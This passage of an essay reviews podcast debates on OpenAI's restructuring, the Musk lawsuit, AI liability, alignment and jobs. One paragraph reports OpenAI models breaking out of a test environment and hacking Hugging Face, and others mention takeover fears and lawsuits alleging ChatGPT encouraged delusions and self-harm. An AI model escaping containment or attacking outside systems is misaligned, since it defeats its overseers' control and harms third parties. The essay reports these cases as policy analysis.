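The deadlines were two or three years, depending on the claim. Musk testified that he came to understand what was happening in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) pointed to old tweets, emails and term sheets suggesting he had believed it years earlier.

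The verdict that Musk had sued too late therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its purpose. The jurors' form covered only the deadlines, The Decoder (2026) reported. Both sides nevertheless claimed more than the verdict established. Musk wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the Daily Journal that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts".

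Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. His antitrust claims, which concern competition rather than the charity's purpose, may also go to a second phase of the trial (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*).

Zingales wrote in 2024 that only the attorney general could bring a case like this. But a donor's claim did reach a jury, which is mildly encouraging for other donors if they sue promptly. McLean was more accurate about precedent, though for a different reason, because a ruling about deadlines gives other charities almost no guidance on what they owe their donors.

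### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general had already achieved more by negotiating. In May 2025, under pressure from both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. That October, the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring on conditions. Delaware's conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and California's are in a memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI. The table compares the result with the old structure and the December 2024 plan. It draws on the analysis that Tyler Whitmer, a litigator and critic of the plan, gave 80,000 Hours.

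| | Capped-profit company | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the company | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the company's directors and can block releases on safety grounds |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Profits above investors' caps | By rumour, about $30 billion | 26 percent, about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold in 15 years |
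| Place of the mission | Overrides profit | No priority over profit | Overrides profit on safety and security only |
| Rights to AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company can sell it, and Microsoft has rights until 2032 |

The nonprofit controls the company through Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors. It can also remove them, but so can two-thirds of the other investors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must report publicly on its mission every year, and California can take disputes to a San Francisco court.

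Zingales was too pessimistic when he said that charters, attorneys general, lawsuits and fiduciary duties "all crumble in front of billions of dollars", and so was McLean when she worried that California would not act. But Zingales was right that a public benefit corporation would not be enough by itself, and the attorneys general added stricter rules. Their solution resembles Chan Loui's idea of a minority stake with special powers over safety. OpenAI's first commitment in the California memorandum is to keep its headquarters in the state, which gives some support to Zingales's suspicion about local politics.

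The floor also held, since the nonprofit's stake was worth a third more than Musk had offered and the nonprofit kept the control he wanted to buy. Much of this was luck with the valuation, because 26 percent of OpenAI at its April 2025 valuation of $300 billion would have been only $78 billion. The bid may have strengthened the nonprofit's bargaining position, but the attorneys general had their own reasons to ask for more, and Delaware hired a financial adviser to check the terms. By the end of 2025 the stake was worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million and gave away $41 million that year.

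OpenAI has had no trouble attracting money since. In June 2026 it filed preliminary paperwork to go public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). This supports Zingales's doubt that investors needed the nonprofit removed, although they did get the profit caps lifted and the nonprofit's control narrowed. Whitmer thought the deal was much better than the December plan but bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. He most regretted the loss of the nonprofit's exclusive claim to AGI.

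### Will the nonprofit use its powers?

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Weissman's claim overlooks Altman's firing, but that firing failed, which is hardly reassuring. Whitmer worried that the safety committee, with four part-time members and no permanent staff, would find it very hard to block a product worth billions.

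A year after the deal, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director from outside the company's board. The critics also objected to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. D'Angelo was on the safety committee when the restructuring took effect. None of this proves that a director put profit before safety, but it makes the board's independence harder to trust.

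The committee's best-known power, to stop a release, also covers only part of the risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stopping a release would not have prevented this, because the models escaped during testing, though the committee is also supposed to oversee how OpenAI develops its models. California's attorney general is investigating the incident.

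The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, writing in Fortune, argued that no corporate form will protect the public by itself. He wants courts to examine how a board reaches its safety decisions, much as they already examine how a board decides to sell a company. Judges would not have to decide what benefits humanity, but a board could follow a careful process and still make a reckless choice.

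A stock-market listing would bring in many more shareholders with an interest in returns. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Class N stock would let the nonprofit keep control of the board even if it sold its entire 26 percent stake. Under the California memorandum, however, the nonprofit's board can give up that stock. The nonprofit would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, and nine of the eleven people deciding would also be directors of the company.

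## Who should answer for AI's harms, and how fast should it spread?

A nonprofit board can restrain only the company it controls, but Mullainathan wanted a rule that would work no matter how many companies were building AI. On Capitalisn't, he suggested that governments leave algorithms alone and make whoever uses one liable for the results. Someone who posted hate speech would be responsible even if a machine had written it.

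### Liability for whoever uses the algorithm

Mullainathan's main example was a hospital that offers its patients a chatbot. A patient can sue for malpractice if a nurse gives bad advice, but nobody is sure who is responsible if a chatbot gives the same advice. The hospital therefore has little reason to worry about *hallucinations*, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Mullainathan would blame "the person under whose banner this advice is being given".

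Suppose the chatbot saves the hospital $3 million a year, but its advice harms ten patients in that time at an average cost of $500,000 each, or $5 million in total. A hospital that doesn't pay for the harm will use the chatbot anyway, while a liable one will refuse. If the developer then halves the number of errors, the harm falls to $2.5 million and the liable hospital will buy the chatbot. So the developer has a reason to fix its product even if patients can sue only the hospital.

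Mullainathan would allow some *safe harbors*, legal exemptions that shield a company from liability under stated conditions. Nobody would have one by default, and the government would need a public reason to grant one. He gave the example of software that reads X-rays for people who cannot see a doctor. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a serious disease and the software finds 16 of them. A clinic that had to pay for the four it missed might close the service, and then all 20 cases would go undetected. He would attach conditions that let the government check whether the software was doing more harm than good.

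Zingales liked the rule but was wary of exemptions. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. He thought the law was well meant but "still haunting us", and he expected technology billionaires to push for something similar for AI. In October 2025 he told Capitalisn't that platforms should be liable when they promote some posts over others. Section 230 covers a whole industry and has no end date. A mistaken exemption for X-ray software would be easier to correct if it were set to expire unless the clinic showed that patients were better off.

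### Crash tests for AI

Zingales thought that strict liability would make businesses cautious. The head of a trucking company, for example, would hesitate to replace drivers with a technology they did not understand. But the company already pays when its drivers cause crashes, so driverless trucks should reduce that bill if they are safer, which is hard to know. McLean thought it dangerous to believe Elon Musk's claims about his self-driving cars, but said that Waymo's might well be safer than human drivers. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Fortune reported Waymo's own analysis, which found 82 percent fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles.

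Zingales wanted public agencies to test AI so that people wouldn't have to rely on companies' word. His model was the car crash test, which he partly credited to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. An agency runs the tests, and they have shown that bigger cars are not always safer. Similar tests of AI would help injured people prove their cases and help the trucking company understand what it was buying.

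McLean doubted this could work for a technology with so many uses. She thought the government might need "10,000 different bureaus" and that the courts would struggle with all the cases. Zingales answered that agencies already check medical devices, cars and other products, so they mainly need more expertise. This is a good answer for X-ray software, but a general chatbot is harder to test because the same person may ask it about a rash and then a divorce.

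Zingales also questioned who would do the testing. He said that people who become AI experts tend to be optimists even before anyone pays them, and he wasn't sure the government had experts who could resist their views. McLean pointed out in February 2025 that Musk was gutting federal agencies for the Trump administration, and neither host had a plan for building them up.

McLean also objected that the worst harms might leave nobody to sue, such as a foreign government using AI to infiltrate the United States, or AI wiping out jobs across whole communities. Zingales said that if the foreign government had worked through Facebook's AI, the victims could sue Facebook. But an attacker can run an open-weight model without going through a company like Facebook. CyberScoop (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had seen a marked rise in attacks since September, with some attackers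 using cheap open models.

Liability is even harder to apply to lost jobs, because an employer who lawfully replaces a worker with software usually owes no damages. Zingales conceded that liability might slow the losses but would not prevent them.

### Two cases from 2026

In October 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Under the conditions described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

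This is close to the kind of experiment Mullainathan wanted, since the state allows a narrow use and watches the results. But permission to prescribe doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. Under his rule Nolla would still be liable, because it offers the prescriptions under its own name. The staged checks could also miss rare mistakes. If the system made a serious mistake once in 2,000 prescriptions, the first 500 would have only about a one in five chance of including one. Doctors would have to keep checking, and liability would give the company a reason to pay for that.

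The lawsuits against OpenAI are a harder test. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

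Zingales had said that liability should fall on the people using AI, not those "generating" it. Taken literally, this would make a teenager who asked ChatGPT about suicide responsible for the answer. Mullainathan's wording works better because it would make OpenAI liable for ChatGPT, which it offers to the public under its own name, and hospitals liable for the chatbots they offer.

Zingales himself offered a better principle in Chicago Booth Review's *Mailbag* (2024), where he argued that responsibility should fall on whoever could most easily fix the problem. He was defending the award against McDonald's to a customer badly burned by its coffee. The company, he said, kept the water especially hot to get more coffee out of its beans. By his standard, a hospital should answer for giving a chatbot work it cannot do, and the developer should answer for faults that only the developer can correct.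 The lawsuits may not settle who is responsible for a chatbot's answers, because a company can be liable for misleading its customers however the law treats those answers.

### Whose values should AI follow?

Zingales thought *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the aims people intend for it, was even harder than liability. Mullainathan's point that people disagree about what is good for nonprofits to do also applies to chatbots. He did not want chatbots to use racist epithets, but noted that many people would accept such words in a joke, and he thought people agreed less often on other questions. Zingales suggested that everyone would want to protect teenagers' mental health, and Mullainathan asked whether Facebook should then ban photos of very thin people in bikinis if the photos contributed to eating disorders.

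Zingales replied that the difficulty of a decision did not excuse ignoring the harm, as he believed Facebook had. He was right, but he did not say how much weight the harm should get. He suggested asking *citizen assemblies*, groups of randomly chosen people who deliberate on a public question. The Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore had defended the idea on an earlier episode.

Mullainathan loved the idea. He imagined citizens voting on specific design choices, and thought governments could try the method first in an ordinary industry such as utilities. He also suggested that different companies might reflect different values. That would suit a country where people disagree, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a company that chose dangerous values.

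An assembly could decide whether a chatbot should give a fourteen-year-old advice on dieting, but not how to make the chatbot follow the decision. Zingales worried about an AI taking over, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and said he was "a little bit at a loss" about how to prevent it. Engineers have not solved this problem either. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so a model may behave well in the situations its developers trained it for and badly elsewhere.

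The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu has also asked whose values count. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes him responding to the idea that AI should serve human aims by asking "Which humans? Whose objectives?" He pointed to the wealth and political influence of AI's leaders, which is also a reason to doubt that they would voluntarily hand decisions to an assembly.

### Should governments slow AI down?

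Zingales wanted to slow the loss of jobs, not stop AI. The pace matters even if the total number of lost jobs stays the same. Suppose an economy can find new work for one million displaced people a year. If AI displaces five million people evenly over five years, few of them wait long for work, but if it displaces them all in the first year, some are still waiting four years later.

Zingales's historical example was the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. He told Capitalisn't that England had massacred them to bring in mechanisation a few years sooner, while France had managed the change better. "Massacre" is too strong. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged some Luddites, but most were not killed. Zingales also gave no evidence that England gained only a few years, and his argument depends on that number. If slowing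 down would have delayed mechanisation by decades, the trade-off looks quite different.

In the earlier *Mailbag* episode, a listener complained that the hosts had dismissed *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone, by assuming people would stop working. The listener said plenty of wealthy Americans work long hours without needing to. Zingales answered that money alone would not make up for lost work, because jobs also give people pride and a place in their community, and losing them had destroyed lives in the Midwest even where people had some income. The listener's example supports Zingales's point, because people who would work without needing the money have more to lose when the work disappears.

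McLean said that many supporters of a basic income are technology billionaires, and that it might suit them to have a class of people with just enough money to consume their products. She called this a conspiracy theory of sorts.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr would have AI spread faster. According to Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, he thinks demographic change and climate change are too urgent to wait. He fears failing institutions more than AI, including intolerance of unorthodox ideas and markets in which nobody can challenge the dominant companies. A year earlier, Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025) noted that he did not rank AI among the three gravest threats to humanity.

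Mokyr's and Zingales's views are closer than they sound, because a government could speed up the use of AI in drug research and still give displaced workers time and money to adapt. But Mokyr's fear about institutions counts against his own advice, because weak institutions are less likely to manage a fast transition well.

### From capability to jobs

How urgent this is depends mostly on how quickly better AI changes the economy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Capitalisn't in October 2025 that it would take decades. He distinguished developing AI from deploying it, or putting it to use in institutions. Doctors, for example, work under medical regulation and can face malpractice suits. Most doctors who used AI did so for tasks such as transcribing notes. Narayanan would speed up deployment where it saves lives, as with self-driving cars, and slow it down elsewhere.

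Zingales thought it was wishful thinking to count on these obstacles when much of Silicon Valley was trying to remove them. McLean feared that AI was "creeping in around the back door". Utah's trial partly supports both sides, because the state relaxed its rules for AI in medicine, but only for one condition and under a doctor's supervision. Chatbots reached schools much more easily. Narayanan complained that the companies took the profits while teachers had to rework their tests and lessons. But another guest, Khan Academy's founder Sal Khan, argues in *Brave New Words* (2024) that AI tutors can improve education.

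The economist Carl Benedikt Frey sees resistance to new technology less favourably. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable* describes his worry that entrenched institutions can block new ideas and even reverse progress. The obstacles Narayanan points to protect patients, but they can also shield a profession from competition.

Narayanan did not expect lawyers to disappear, because cheaper legal work would lead people to file more lawsuits. He recalled a newspaper article from more than 15 years earlier that predicted fewer lawyers, but their number had since grown a lot. The argument depends, though, on how much labour AI saves. To keep the same lawyers busy, the number of cases must double if each takes half as many hours, and rise tenfold if each takes a tenth as many.

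Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects the "messiest" jobs to last, not the hardest, according to Capitalisn't. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he argued that AI replaces a worker only when it can complete a task alone, a point he calls the *autonomy threshold*. Below that threshold, AI helps the worker, much as cruise control helps a driver.

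Garicano thinks only a few percent of jobs consist of well-defined tasks whose results are easy to check. Most combine several kinds of work. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but employers are hiring them at a record rate. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. Workers are at risk when employers can separate these tasks cheaply, give the thinking to AI, and leave a simpler job that many more people can do for less pay.

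Garicano also thinks some jobs will survive because someone has to be accountable when things go wrong. Mullainathan's liability rule would strengthen this effect, since a hospital that pays for errors has more reason to keep a doctor in charge. But keeping senior jobs does not help people who can't get a first job. On Epoch After Hours, Garicano worried that AI would take the entry-level work people learn from, a problem McLean had also raised about junior lawyers.

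Acemoglu is less confident that the market will favour AI that helps workers. According to the notes for his August 2026 episode of Capitalisn't, he expects AI designed to replace labour to hold down wages. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can Liberalism Survive This Kind of Capitalism?*, he said most of the battle would be won if talented engineers set out to build "more human complementary AI". That seems too hopeful, because their employers would still have to find such AI more profitable than replacing workers.

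### The evidence in late 2026

AI has improved much faster than the hosts and Narayanan expected. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Language models were not reaching diminishing returns, which Zingales had raised as a possibility after the Narayanan interview.

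Narayanan had also said that language models lacked the spark behind radical new ideas, and that this spark might not come from companies selling chatbots. A year later, OpenAI's models had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, as saying the proof introduces a completely new construction.

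His main claim, that economic change would come slowly, has held up better. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that output per hour rose only 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests, much like Garicano, that AI may take over many tasks without taking over whole jobs. But these figures are of little use for judging the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, after the quarter had ended, and Zingales noted that computers also took years to show up in productivity statistics.

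Labour's share of income is more worrying. The International Business Times (2026) reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American income in the third quarter, and that 2026 could be the first year their share falls below half since records began in 1929. This fits Acemoglu's warning, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. The share can also fall while wages rise, if profits rise faster.

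Several guests thought AI investment was, or might be, a bubble, meaning that investors had paid more than future profits would justify. Mokyr considered this normal for a new technology. McLean thought AI could be both a bubble and a transformation. The economist Jared Bernstein takes a similar view in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), calling it "probably a bubble" but expecting large productivity gains.

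Share prices have since given them some support. According to 24/7 Wall St. (2026), an index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November, though this does not prove that the investment was wasted. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that AI investment had helped drive growth. McLean had warned about this dependence a year earlier, because a collapse in AI spending would hurt the whole economy.

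A crash would not necessarily give workers more time. Narayanan pointed out that AI chips lose their value quickly, so a long slump could leave less useful equipment behind than the railway bubbles did. But companies could keep using their existing models, and falling sales would give them more reason to cut staff. Zingales recalled that productivity grew rapidly during the Great Depression while millions were out of work, and he thought an AI bust could have the same result.
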